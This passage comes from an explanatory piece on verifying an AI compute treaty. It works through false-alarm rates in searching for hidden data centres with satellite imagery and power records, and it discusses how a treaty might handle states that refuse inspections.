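More tests also produce more false alarms. If inspectors ran a balance for each of 200 sites every quarter, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, they would have to investigate about eight honest operators a year, which is manageable. Searching a whole country is much harder, because almost no buildings contain undeclared compute and even a low false-alarm rate would flag many of them.

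Suppose a search covers a million buildings, four of which are hidden data centres. If analysts of satellite images recognised half of the hidden sites and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other buildings, their list would have about 10,000 buildings, only two of them hidden data centres. Checking the list against power records might help. If that check kept half of the hidden sites and 1 per cent of the other buildings, the list would shrink to about 100 buildings, only one of them a hidden data centre.

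Combining the two tests would probably not rule out every wrongly flagged building. A cold store, for example, has large cooling equipment and a steady electricity load because it has to keep goods cold, so both tests are likely to flag it. If 20 per cent of the wrongly flagged buildings had a steady load, 2,000 would remain. Inspectors therefore have to choose between following up every site that either source flags, which finds more hidden sites, and following up only those that both flag, which wastes fewer visits.

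Inspectors eventually have to enter the suspicious buildings. A state might refuse to let them in, and Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal itself as a violation. That rule would be easier to defend for a list of 100 buildings than for one of 2,000, especially if some were military sites that contained other secrets. Negotiators would have to agree in advance how many inspections each side could demand per year and how much evidence it had to show first.
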